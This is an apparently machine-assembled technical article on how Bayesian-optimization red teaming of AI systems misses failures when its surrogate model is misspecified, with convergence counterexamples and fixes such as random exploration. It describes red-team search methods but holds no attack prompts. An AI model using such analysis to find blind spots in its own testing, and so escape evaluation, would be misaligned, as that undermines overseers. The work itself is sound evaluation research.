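# Blind spots of optimization-driven red teaming when its surrogate model is wrong

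## How a surrogate model decides what a red team tests

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system fail. The system under test, called the target, might be a chatbot that sometimes gives abusive answers or a driving program that sometimes misses a pedestrian. A scorer, which can be a classifier, a simulator check or a person, assigns a failure score to the target's behaviour on each input. Some red teams write every test by hand. Others start from a pool, a large set of candidate inputs, and must choose a small part to try.

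In optimization-driven red teaming, an algorithm chooses which inputs to test. It fits a lightweight predictive model, the surrogate, to the scores of the inputs already tried, then queries the target with inputs that the surrogate predicts will cause failures. Good predictions save many queries. But if the surrogate is wrong about part of the input pool and its predictions there have low uncertainty, the search can use all its queries elsewhere and miss an entire class of failures.

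### Costly queries and rare failures

Testing a large model is slow and expensive. A single output can take seconds, and grading it may require a paid human rater or a second expensive model. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on evaluating generative models, estimates that a full evaluation across several models and datasets takes thousands of dollars and days of computing. Developers often test on a random subset instead, which may contain none of the rare failures that matter most.

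Failures can be very rare. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee et al., 2023) reports that only 0.8% of inputs drawn at random from one pool led a chatbot to an offensive reply. At that rate, a red team that tries 100 random inputs has a 45% chance of finding no failures.

A surrogate helps a red team find more failures per query than random sampling does. Huang and colleagues gave their method 100 queries to find questions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model would answer wrongly. On school mathematics problems, 7.0% of randomly chosen questions produced a failure, compared with 30.0% of those the surrogate selected. On questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, the rates were 17.3% and 48.0%. The failures found with the surrogate were also more alike. On the paper's measure of how much the failures varied in meaning, random sampling scored 1.00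 on both tasks, while the surrogate method scored about 0.7.

A failure rate is the share of queries that produce a failure. It does not measure recall, the share of all existing failures that the search found. A search can have a high failure rate while repeatedly finding the same kind of mistake.

### One round of the search

Most of the searches discussed here use Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the highest value of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) and a recent robotics review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), describe the same standard loop. For a red team, it runs as follows.

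1. The red team queries a small initial set of inputs, usually random ones, and records their failure scores.
2. It fits a surrogate to those scores. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried input a predicted mean and a standard deviation.
3. It computes an acquisition function, a rule that turns the mean and standard deviation into a priority, for the untried inputs.
4. It sends the input with the highest priority to the target, and the scorer grades the result.
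5. It adds the new score to the data, refits the surrogate and goes back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Only steps 1 and 4 query the target. The other steps are arithmetic and take little compute by comparison. Step 1 is also the only step where the surrogate doesn't influence what the red team tests, and it is usually short, since Frazier puts the typical total budget at a few hundred evaluations. If a class of failures makes up 0.1% of the pool, 50 random starting queries have about a 5% chance of including one of them, and after that, finding the class depends on the surrogate.

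### Where the prediction and its uncertainty come from

A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs. Using the kernel means assuming that inputs with high similarity will have similar failure scores. For text, the red team usually converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the kernel compares the embeddings.

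After n queries, the predicted mean μₙ(x) and variance σₙ²(x) of the failure score at an untried input x are

μₙ(x) = m(x) + kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + τ²I)⁻¹ (yₙ − mₙ)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + τ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

Here m(x) is the score the model predicts at x before it has any data. The vector mₙ lists those scores for the n inputs already tried, and yₙ lists their observed scores. The vector kₙ(x) holds the kernel's similarity between x and each tried input, and the matrix Kₙ holds the similarities among the tried inputs. The variance of the noise in the scores is τ², I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ marks a transposed vector. The standard deviation σₙ(x) is the square root of the model's variance at x.

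The mean starts at its prior value and moves toward the scores of similar inputs. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and shrinks as the search tries inputs similar to x under the kernel.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021) note in passing, in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, that the observed scores yₙ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. This matters for red teaming because, as long as the kernel stays fixed, badly wrong predictions don't widen the model's uncertainty estimate, and each new query can only narrow it. Many implementations re-estimate the kernel's parameters as scores arrive, so wrong predictions can change the uncertainty estimate indirectly, but the re-estimate uses only inputs that the search chose to try.

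The surrogate's stated uncertainty is therefore only as reliable as its kernel. Bogunovic and Krause call a mismatch between the surrogate's assumptions and the true function "misspecification", and list among its causes choosing the wrong kernel, assuming too much smoothness, and misestimating the parameters. This can easily happen with text. For example, a question about the dose of a medicine may have nearly the same embedding with or without a remark that the patient is a small child, even if the target handles one version well and the other badly.

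### Two rules for choosing the next query

Expected improvement is the most common acquisition function. Write b for the best failure score found so far. If a query at x returned the score f(x), the improvement would be f(x) − b, or zero if f(x) fell short of b. Expected improvement is the average of that quantity over the surrogate's predictions:

EIₙ(x) = (μₙ(x) − b) Φ(z) + σₙ(x) φ(z), where z = (μₙ(x) − b) / σₙ(x)

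The number z measures how many standard deviations the prediction lies above or below the best score. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal bell curve at z. Expected improvement rises with both the predicted mean and the standard deviation, so an input with an uncertain prediction can outrank one with a higher predicted mean. Qin, Klabjan and Russo write in *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* that it is "widely known to be too greedy", but people still use it because it is simple and handles uncertainty coherently.

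The upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate of the score:

UCBₙ(x) = μₙ(x) + √β σₙ(x)

The number β sets how much weight uncertainty receives. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) let β grow slowly with the number of queries and proved limits on the search's regret, which is how far its scores fall short of the highest possible score.

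### How a region drops out of the search

Suppose the scorer grades from −1 (harmless) to 1 (severe), with failures above 0, and the best score so far is exactly 0. The surrogate predicts a mean of −0.9 for some region of the pool. The priority that region gets for testing then depends almost entirely on the predicted standard deviation. The table compares two standard deviations under three acquisition rules. The last row uses the rule of Huang and colleagues, which gives an input a priority equal to its variance if its mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations (here two) reaches the failure threshold, and zero otherwise.

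| Quantity for a region with predicted mean −0.9 | Standard deviation 0.6 | Standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a failure | 6.7% | about 10^-19 |
| Expected improvement | about 0.018 | about 10^-21 |
| Upper confidence bound with β = 4 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Priority under the rule of Huang and colleagues | 0.36 | 0 |

If the surrogate's standard deviation for the region is 0.6, the region is a reasonable candidate for testing. If it is 0.1, a failure would lie nine standard deviations above the prediction, and in practice the search will never go there. The calculation doesn't include the number of failures the region actually contains, so the priorities would be the same even if every input in it caused a severe failure.

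A single query can reduce the surrogate's standard deviation at an untested input from 0.6 to 0.1. If the Gaussian process starts with a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6 everywhere, and one noise-free query returns −0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 × √(1 − 0.986²), or 0.1, at any input whose kernel correlation with the queried one is 0.986. One harmless answer therefore rules out every input that is nearly identical to the one tried, according to the kernel.

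A single query inside the region would expose the mistake. If it returned 0.8, the predicted mean at that input would jump from −0.9 to 0.8. At a neighbour with the same standard deviation and a remaining correlation of 0.9, the mean would rise by 0.9 × 1.7, to about 0.63, and the search would query the region next. When the surrogate wrongly predicts high failure scores, the search corrects the error by querying those inputs and getting low scores back. But it doesn't query inputs where the surrogate confidently predicts low scores, so those predictions stay in place even when they are wrong.

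Under the expected improvement rule, finding a higher-scoring failure elsewhere makes the dismissed region even less attractive to test, because the rule rewards beating the best score rather than finding another failure. If the search finds a failure with a score of 0.7, b rises to 0.7 and the region's expected improvement drops from about 10^-21 to about 4 × 10^-60.

Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023) observe in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* that expected improvement values this small can "vanish numerically in many regions". In the example, double-precision arithmetic would round the value to zero if the standard deviation were 0.02. Their remedy, which *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) also examines, is to compute the logarithm of expected improvement by a numerically stable method. This makes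 the highest expected improvement easier for an optimizer to find, often much easier. The dismissed region still ranks last, because a logarithm preserves order and the two values in the table become roughly −4 and −48.

### Three ways to miss a failure

A failing input may lie outside the pool, which is far smaller than the set of things a user could type, and no ranking of the pool will surface it. Huang and colleagues address this by having a language model write new test cases. The model imitates "anchor" inputs, which are the pool inputs with the highest acquisition values, so the surrogate still influences the new test cases. Huang and colleagues found that anchors about counting apples tended to yield more problems about counting apples, and they added a rule that picks the topic independently of the anchors.

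The search may also query a failing input without the scorer recognizing the failure. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote them, had answered 8 wrongly. On 5 of those 8, the target gave the same wrong answer, so comparing the two answers would show no failure. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their failure rates as lower bounds. Fitting the surrogate to a mistaken low score can also lower its predictions for similar inputs.

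The search can also miss a failing input that is in the pool and that the scorer would flag, because the surrogate ranks it too low to be tried. Optimization itself introduces this loss, since a random sample of the same size would give the input the same chance as any other. A bigger pool does not help, and neither does a better scorer, because the scorer never receives the target's response to that input.

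### Blind spots and regions waiting their turn

A blind spot is a group of failing inputs that the search never queries because the surrogate ranks them too low. An untested region is not necessarily a blind spot, because most of the pool is untested at any moment and the search may still query much of it later.

The region with a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has an expected improvement of 0.018. Another input with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an expected improvement of 0.025, so it is tested first. If that input turns out harmless, its expected improvement falls to zero, and the region may be next. If the region's standard deviation were 0.1 instead, the expected improvement of every other input in the pool would have to fall below 10^-21 before the region was tested. A search that never repeats a query would eventually test the region by exhausting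 the pool. But a red team that could test the whole pool would not need an optimizer, so "never" here means "not before the budget runs out."

The upper confidence bound can bring neglected regions forward because β grows with each query, but the growth is slow. For a finite pool, Srinivas and colleagues set β at query t to 2 log(Nt²π²/6δ), where N is the number of inputs in the pool and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With a million inputs and δ = 0.1, the weight √β starts at about 5.8 standard deviations. The dismissed region's bound reaches 0 only when the weight reaches 9, which takes about 150,000 queries, and the bound would still have to beat every other input's. In their experiments, they got better results after dividing β by five. With that change, the weight would take about 10^40 queries to reach 9, far more than the pool could supply.

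Vazquez and Bect (2007) proved in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* that, under certain conditions, expected improvement eventually queries arbitrarily close to every point of the search space. The main condition is that the kernel lets the standard deviation at a point shrink to zero only if queries come arbitrarily close to that point. If the search permanently avoided a region, the standard deviation there would stay above a fixed positive level, and so would the expected improvement. But the highest expected improvement across the search space must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to zero as the search continues, so the neglected region would eventually have the highest expected improvement and the search would query it.

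The proof puts no limit on how long this takes, so it guarantees little to a team with a few hundred queries. It also assumes that the true function fits the kernel and that the kernel's parameters stay fixed after an initial batch of queries. The common Matérn kernels meet the condition on the standard deviation, but according to *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (2011), the popular Gaussian kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, does not. The same paper notes that if the search keeps adjusting the kernel's parameters, expected improvement can fail to converge on the maximum even with unlimited queries.

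## Two proofs that a search can miss the best point forever

Vazquez and Bect proved that expected improvement eventually searches everywhere if the kernel is of a suitable kind and its parameters stay fixed. Two later results show that when one of these conditions fails, expected improvement can leave part of the search space untested even with unlimited queries. In one, the search re-estimates the surrogate's scale as scores come in. In the other, the kernel stays fixed but models the function as extremely smooth.

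Both proofs start with a function on which the search never enters some region, then add a tall peak inside that region and change nothing else. The search chooses each query from the scores of its earlier queries. The peak alters none of those scores, so the search follows the same path and misses the peak. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* starts from the general rule that an algorithm finds the maximum of every continuous function if and only if, on every continuous function, its queries come arbitrarily close to every point.

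### How re-estimating the scale removes the uncertainty

A Gaussian process's kernel has a scale v, the variance the surrogate assigns to an input before it has any data. The predicted variance at an input x after n queries is

σₙ²(x) = v uₙ²(x)

where uₙ(x) depends only on which inputs the search has tried. It is about 1 far from all of them and, if scores have no noise, 0 at each of them.

A red team rarely knows v in advance, and with a fixed guess the observed scores would never affect the stated uncertainty. The usual remedy is maximum likelihood, which picks the v that makes the observed scores most probable. With the rest of the kernel held fixed, the estimate is

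v̂ₙ = Qₙ / n, where Qₙ = (yₙ − m̂)ᵀ Cₙ⁻¹ (yₙ − m̂)

Here yₙ lists the observed scores, m̂ is the surrogate's estimate of the average score, and Cₙ holds the correlations among the tried inputs. Qₙ measures how much the surrogate must vary to pass through every observed score.

If the true function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, each new score would add about v to Qₙ, and the average Qₙ/n would settle near v. If the function is smoother than such a draw, the surrogate soon predicts its scores well, so later scores add almost nothing to Qₙ while n keeps growing. Bull (2011) proved in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* that Qₙ never exceeds R². Here R is the function's norm under the kernel, a fixed number that is larger for taller and more rapidly varying functions. The estimated variance, Qₙ/n, is therefore at most R²/n. Each query lowers this bound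 for the whole search space, including regions far from any input the search has tried.

To see the effect on expected improvement, suppose Qₙ stays at 9, so the estimated standard deviation is 3/√n. One region is so far from every query that uₙ is 1, and the surrogate predicts a score there 1 below the best found. Elsewhere, the search has been exploring a plateau where the predicted score equals the best found, and uₙ is 1/n at the plateau's least explored point.

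| Queries so far | Estimated standard deviation, √v̂ₙ | Expected improvement in the unexplored region | Expected improvement on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 3 × 10^-5 | 0.0012 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 3 × 10^-13 | 0.00015 |
| 20,000 | 0.021 | about 10^-488 | 4 × 10^-7 |

After 9 queries, the unexplored region has the highest expected improvement. After 100, its expected improvement is about 35 times lower than the plateau's, and it stays lower from then on. This is because expected improvement falls exponentially with the number of queries, n, where the predicted score is below the best score found, but only as a power of n where the two are equal, as on the plateau. The search then spends its queries checking the plateau in ever finer detail.

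Bull's convergence guarantee for a fixed scale shows the same problem in another form. Write s for the square root of v. The bound on the search's error contains the factor

(R + s) τ(R/s) / τ(−R/s), where τ(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

This is constant when s is fixed, but when s = R/√n it grows roughly like e^(n/2), which outweighs the part of the bound that shrinks.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) view maximum likelihood more favourably. They found the same 1/n decline in the estimated variance for smooth functions, but showed that the estimate rises to compensate when functions are rougher than the surrogate expects. With maximum likelihood, the stated standard deviation shrinks at worst √n times faster than the true error, while with a fixed scale the overconfidence can be much greater.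 But their result assumes that the queries cover the space fairly evenly, which isn't true of a search that has stopped visiting a region.

### Bull's counterexample

Bull's Theorem 3 applies to kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, with the scale estimated by maximum likelihood. For any small probability ε, there is a smooth function and a δ > 0 such that, with probability above 1 − ε, the best score found stays at least δ below the maximum forever. The result still holds if the search also re-estimates the kernel's length scales within fixed limits. It also holds for any other rule for estimating the scale that divides Qₙ by something growing faster than log n.

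Bull states the proof for minimization. Turned round for a search that maximizes a failure score, it runs as follows.

1. Choose a region small enough that the starting queries will probably all miss it. Let the function equal 0 everywhere outside the region and fall smoothly to a flat floor of −1 inside it.
2. The starting queries return 0, which is already this function's maximum. The search may later try the floor and get −1. But if it kept returning there, the expected improvement on the floor would eventually drop below that on the plateau, so it visits the floor only a finite number of times.
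3. A finite number of queries cannot fill the floor. Some small patch of it stays untested, and Bull shows how to choose a patch in advance that the search will miss with probability close to 1.
4. Add a smooth spike of height 2 inside the patch. The function's maximum is now 1, but the search sees the same scores as before and its best result remains 0.

In a red team's terms, the spike is a severe failure surrounded by inputs that received the most harmless grades.

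The function is simple to draw, and Bull calls it reasonable to optimize. But it has probability zero under the surrogate, because a random draw from the Gaussian process is never exactly constant over an interval. Failure scores can realistically have flat stretches. If a scorer gives the same grade to every polite refusal, the score is constant over a large part of the pool.

Bull credits an earlier case to Locatelli, who in 1997 studied expected improvement with a Brownian motion surrogate, which models very jagged functions on a line. The search comes arbitrarily close to every point if the surrogate's parameters are fixed, but it may not converge at all if they are estimated.

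The same kind of failure can happen within a small budget. Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, built a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a broad bump of height 2 at 0.1 and a bump of height 4 at 0.9 that was ten times narrower. They ran expected improvement while estimating the kernel's parameters from the data. Unless a query hit the narrow bump by luck, the surrogate's uncertainty estimates became too small and the search had not found the bump after 60 queries. This happened whether they used maximum likelihood or averaged over many plausible parameter values.

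Sixty uniformly random queries would have had about a 70% chance of placing at least one within 0.01 of the narrow bump's centre, where the score is above 2.4, higher than anywhere on the broad bump. Wang and de Freitas designed this artificial example to make the search fail, but it shows that the problem can appear without an enormous number of queries.

### Yarotsky's search that closes in on one point

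Uncertainty can also disappear without re-estimating parameters. In *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, Yarotsky keeps every parameter fixed and uses the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²). The search space is the interval from −1 to 1. Converted to maximization, the score is f(x) = exp(−x²). The search starts at x = 0, where the score reaches its maximum of 1.

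This function has the same shape as the kernel, so after one query the surrogate's predicted mean is correct at every input. The search continues only because of the predicted uncertainty. Yarotsky computed the first ten queries.

| Query | Input | Score returned (rounded) | Expected improvement when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
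| 4 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 0.0036 | 1.00 | 3.4 × 10^-6 |
| 7 | −7.3 × 10^-6 | 1.00 | 1.4 × 10^-11 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10^-11 | 1.00 | 2.2 × 10^-22 |
| 9 | −4.1 × 10^-22 | 1.00 | 4.5 × 10^-44 |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10^-44 | 1.00 | 1.7 × 10^-87 |

The search takes three wide steps and then closes in on its starting point. Yarotsky proved that the queries converge to 0. Only finitely many of them therefore lie outside any given interval around 0, so the search never fills some gaps. The widest gap in the computed path runs from 0.23 to 0.77, about a quarter of the search space.

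A peak fits easily inside that gap. Add to the score the function

h(x) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − t²)), where t = (x − 0.5)/0.2

for inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, and zero elsewhere. This bump has derivatives of every order, even at its edges. It raises the score at 0.5 from 0.78 to 1.78, well above the value of 1 at the starting point. None of the queries touches it, so the search produces exactly the same path and reports a maximum of 1.

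The surrogate's standard deviation at 0.5 starts at 1 and falls to about 0.63, 0.53, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01 after each of the first five queries, so the search quickly becomes unlikely to query that point. After the fifth query, the predicted score there is 0.78, some 20 standard deviations below the best score found so far. The true score is about 90 standard deviations above the prediction. The standard deviation is this small even though the nearest query is still 0.27 away, more than an eighth of the width of the search space.

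### Why the Gaussian kernel allows this

Vazquez and Bect require the kernel to have what they call the "no-empty-ball" property, which means that if the predicted variance at a point falls to zero, every ball around that point contains a query.

For the Matérn kernels, the property follows from a short argument. With the scale v set to 1, the surrogate's error on any function f that fits the kernel obeys

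|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ σₙ(x) ‖f‖

where ‖f‖ is the function's norm. Suppose every query stays outside some ball around x. The functions that fit a Matérn kernel include smooth bumps confined to that ball. Such a bump equals zero at every query, so the surrogate predicts zero at x, and the error there is the bump's height. The standard deviation at x must then be at least the bump's height divided by its norm, however many queries the search makes elsewhere. The surrogate remains uncertain because a hidden bump is compatible with its assumptions.

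No such bump fits the Gaussian kernel. Its functions are analytic, which means that their values on any small interval determine their values everywhere else. Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, used this to prove that queries filling one small region drive the predicted variance to zero across the whole space. On an interval, Yarotsky showed, any infinite set of distinct queries has the same effect. After K queries x₁, …, x_K, the variance at x is

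e^F(K) (x − x₁)² (x − x₂)² ⋯ (x − x_K)²

up to a factor between e^(−K) and e^(2K). The function F(K) falls so fast that, for the Gaussian kernel, the first term shrinks roughly like 1/K!. The distances between x and the queries hardly matter by comparison, and the uncertainty collapses everywhere.

This also explains why the path converges to 0. An input is worth trying only if its predicted score is within a few standard deviations of the best. Near 0, the predicted score of an input x is about x² below the best. As the standard deviation falls, the interval of inputs worth trying shrinks around 0, and each query there reduces the uncertainty further.

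### Functions and kernels for which the search does converge

Both theorems concern specially constructed functions, and several later results limit how far they apply. *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments* (Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger, 2016) responds directly to Yarotsky. It proves that expected improvement converges with probability 1 if the true function is a random draw from the surrogate's own Gaussian process and such draws are continuous, so functions like Yarotsky's have probability zero under the model's assumptions. The proof doesn't need the no-empty-ball property, so it also covers the Gaussian kernel.

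This result gives a red team limited reassurance because it assumes that the surrogate is not misspecified. The search will eventually find the worst failure if the failure score behaves like a draw from the surrogate's prior. Bull had already warned against "placing too much faith in the model", since doing so can exclude functions that people want to optimize. Bect and colleagues also concede that any fixed sequence of inputs that gradually fills the space converges, even though it ignores the scores. Their result therefore shows that expected improvement converges under this assumption, but gives no reason to prefer it.

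In a follow-up paper, *Univariate interpolation by exponential functions and Gaussian RBFs*, Yarotsky (2012) proved that expected improvement with a Gaussian kernel converges exponentially fast when the function is analytic in a large enough domain around the interval. An analytic function's values on any one interval determine its values everywhere else, so it cannot contain a bump like the one at 0.5, which leaves the rest of the function unchanged. The Gaussian kernel is therefore an excellent choice if failures vary this regularly, but a risky one if a small group of inputs can fail independently of its surroundings.

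Vazquez and Bect had proved convergence for fixed Matérn kernels, and Bull's Theorem 2 gives its rate. If the kernel's smoothness ν is at most 1, the error after n queries in d dimensions shrinks like n^(−ν/d), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can guarantee a faster rate over the same functions. For smoother kernels, the proved rate is n^(−1/d).

### Repairing the scale estimate

Bull prevents the variance estimate from shrinking by setting v̂ₙ equal to Qₙ, without dividing by n. Qₙ never falls as data arrive, so the search continues to explore. In the numerical example above, the estimated standard deviation would stay at 3. After 20,000 queries, the unexplored region would still have an expected improvement of 0.76, compared with 0.00006 on the plateau, so the search would query the unexplored region next.

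The repair also needs a rule for when all the scores so far are identical. Qₙ is then zero, so expected improvement is zero everywhere and the surrogate gives no guidance. Bull requires the search to break such ties in a way that would fill the space, for example by choosing at random. A red team could easily start in this position if failures are rare and its scorer gives every harmless reply the same grade.

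With these changes the search recovers the convergence rates of a fixed kernel for each individual function, but the constant in front of the rate depends on the ratio between the function's true norm R and the estimate √Qₙ, and can be arbitrarily large. Bull observes that a function can appear from the data to have a very small norm when it has a spike somewhere the search has not yet looked. Every method of estimating the norm has this problem, because it can use only the scores observed so far. The corrected search will eventually reach the spike, but we can't tell from its data how long that will take.

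Other repairs deal with the kernel's length scales, which determine how far the surrogate generalizes from each query. Wang and de Freitas lower the largest allowed length scale whenever five queries in a row are at inputs where the surrogate is already nearly certain. This increases the uncertainty elsewhere, and the search then found the narrow peak of their two-bump function. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) gradually enlarges the set of functions the surrogate considers possible, slowly enough to preserve a convergence guarantee. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) instead divides the queries among several candidate settings, some of which may be misspecified, according to how well each performs.

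The search also determines which data the surrogate is fitted to. *Provably Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Estimation* (2023) shows that parameters fitted to a search's queries can differ from those fitted to independent random samples of the same function. A surrogate fitted mostly to points from one promising area may model the rest of the pool as if the score varied the same way there.

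### The case for a random share of queries

The simplest repair is to ignore the surrogate at each step with a fixed probability ε and pick an input uniformly at random, using expected improvement otherwise. Bull proves (Theorem 5) that this restores near-optimal rates of n^(−ν/d), up to logarithmic factors, for every finite smoothness ν. The result holds even when the search keeps the faulty maximum likelihood estimate of the scale. The bound is also uniform over all functions up to a given norm, which Bull could not prove for the corrected scale estimate alone.

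The proof relies on the random queries spreading through the whole space. After n queries, about εn are random, and with high probability every point is close to one of them. That limits the surrogate's uncertainty everywhere and how tall a peak of a given norm can be between neighbouring queries. In Bull's counterexample, if the patch containing the spike occupied 1% of the space and 10% of the queries were random, a random query would land in the patch once every 1,000 queries on average.

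Bull mentions 0.1 and 0.01 as values of ε from earlier work on reinforcement learning, and advises tuning ε to the problem. Setting ε to 1 would lose the guarantee in general, because the search would no longer use earlier results to refine its best one.

Random queries appear to reduce performance little. De Ath (2019), in *Greed is Good*, tested mostly greedy searches with occasional random queries on ten benchmark functions in 1 to 10 dimensions. These searches generally performed at least as well as the usual acquisition functions, and better in the higher dimensions. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023), in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, built an algorithm that explores only by random sampling, within a region that shrinks as the search rules out poor areas. It achieves the best possible order of regret, with or without noise, and avoids the computation needed to maximize an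 acquisition function. But the shrinking step still relies on the surrogate, so a misspecified surrogate could presumably exclude a region that contains failures.

### What the theorems imply for 20,000 queries

A search that never repeats an input eventually tests everything in a finite pool, so Bull's and Yarotsky's constructions cannot hide a peak from it forever. But with a million inputs and 20,000 queries, the search leaves 98% of the pool untested.

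The counterexamples show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are. Their mechanisms can still be checked at realistic budgets. Bull's inequality holds at every n, and at 20,000 queries it limits the estimated standard deviation to R/141. A real failure score may have a large R, and Qₙ may still be growing then, so the limit alone doesn't prove that exploration has stopped. A red team can look at how its own scale estimate has changed during the search.

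Yarotsky's result is harder to transfer, for three reasons that Yarotsky gives. The theorem covers one dimension, while most applications have more. Realistic budgets may be too small for the long-run behaviour to matter. And occasionally taking a query from a fixed sequence that fills the space would restore convergence. Dimension matters because the variance collapses in a process much like fitting a polynomial. Five queries determine a polynomial of degree 4 in one variable, but the same degree in 10 variables takes 1,001. In 100 variables, 20,000 queries are enough for degree 2 but not for degree 3. A surrogate working with long text embeddings is therefore unlikely to lose its uncertainty across the whole space after a handful of queries, though it can still do so among inputs that the kernel treats as nearly identical. Yarotsky still recommends a rougher kernel, such as a Matérn, for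 general use, partly because the Gaussian kernel also causes numerical trouble. The ten-step calculation needed 300 decimal digits of precision, while ordinary double precision has about 16.

The convergence theorems give just as little assurance at this scale. At a rate of n^(−1/d), halving the guaranteed error takes 2^d times as many queries, or 1,024 times as many in 10 dimensions. 20,000 queries spread evenly through a 10-dimensional cube cover fewer than three positions along each axis. The theory is also less developed for noisy scores, which are common with chatbots because the same prompt can produce different replies. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) gives the first proof that expected improvement converges with noise when the true function is a draw from the surrogate's prior.

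Choosing a share of the queries at random gives a guarantee for a finite budget without any assumption about the kernel. If a tenth of 20,000 queries are uniformly random, the search tests about 2,000 inputs regardless of the surrogate's predictions. A class of failures that makes up 0.1% of the pool has an 86% chance of appearing at least once among those inputs, even if the surrogate ranks every member of the class last.

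## What regret bounds promise when the surrogate is only roughly right

Bull and Yarotsky showed that expected improvement can miss the best input forever on specially built functions. Regret bounds cover the milder case where the surrogate's error is limited. They limit how much a search loses over a given number of queries, and recent work shows how that limit grows with the error.

### Regret, approximation error and information gain

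Let f(x) be the true failure score of an input and x* the input with the highest score. The regret of query t is f(x*) − f(x_t), and the cumulative regret R_T is the sum over T queries. Simple regret is the regret of the best query. If the highest possible score is 1 and three queries return 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the cumulative regret is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the simple regret is 0.1. Simple regret never exceeds the average regret, R_T/T, so if the average falls to zero as T grows, the best score found approaches f(x*). Researchers therefore usually try to prove a bound on R_T that grows more slowly than T.

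The usual proofs assume that f has a norm of at most B under the surrogate's kernel, where B is a number chosen in advance. Bogunovic and Krause require only that some function g in this class stays close to f everywhere. The approximation error is

ε = min_g max_x |f(x) − g(x)|

With many common kernels, a large enough B makes ε as small as desired for any continuous f. But the regret bounds also grow with B, and approximating sharp features closely takes a large B. Under a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, making a narrow peak ten times narrower multiplies its norm by about 300.

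The bounds also depend on the maximum information gain, which is the most that T noisy queries could reveal about a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process:

γ_T = max ½ log det(I + K_T/τ²)

K_T and τ² are the surrogate's similarity matrix and noise variance, as before, and the maximum is over all choices of T inputs. If many inputs are similar under the kernel, a few queries remove most of the surrogate's uncertainty about the pool, and γ_T stays small. For the Gaussian kernel, γ_T grows like a power of log T. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν in d dimensions, it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

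Suppose a red team sorts its pool into 20 topics and uses a kernel that gives two inputs a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. The surrogate then gives all inputs on a topic the same failure score. The best single value for a topic lies midway between its lowest and highest scores, so ε is half the largest spread of scores within any topic. With τ = 1, γ_T equals 10 ln(1 + T/20), which is about 69 after 20,000 queries.

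### Why the usual confidence bounds fail

The upper confidence bound search of Srinivas and colleagues relies on an interval around each prediction. If the surrogate's assumptions are correct, then with high probability

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β σ(x)

at every input and after every query. When f lies outside the class, each observed score is g(x) plus a fixed error between −ε and ε, plus noise. The noise partly cancels as queries accumulate, but the fixed errors can all point the same way. The interval doesn't widen to allow for them, because the formula for σ contains no scores.

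Bogunovic and Krause prove that after t queries these errors can move the predicted mean at x by at most

(ε√t/τ) σ_t(x)

The factor √t appears because a list of t errors, each no larger than ε, has a Euclidean length of at most ε√t. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the mean could be off by 2 standard deviations after 400 queries and by 14 after 20,000 queries.

Their first algorithm, EC-GP-UCB, adds this amount to the search's exploration bonus. It queries the input that maximizes

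μ(x) + (√β + ε√t/τ) σ(x)

The enlarged bonus sends more queries to topics that look harmless. Suppose one of the 20 topics always scores 0.5 and every query so far on another has returned −1. In a search of 20,000 queries, the harmless-looking topic gets about 11 queries with an ordinary weight of 5 standard deviations and about 140 with the enlarged bonus and ε = 0.1. If 1% of the inputs on that topic are severe failures and the search picks inputs there at random, its chance of finding at least one failure rises from about 10% to about 75%.

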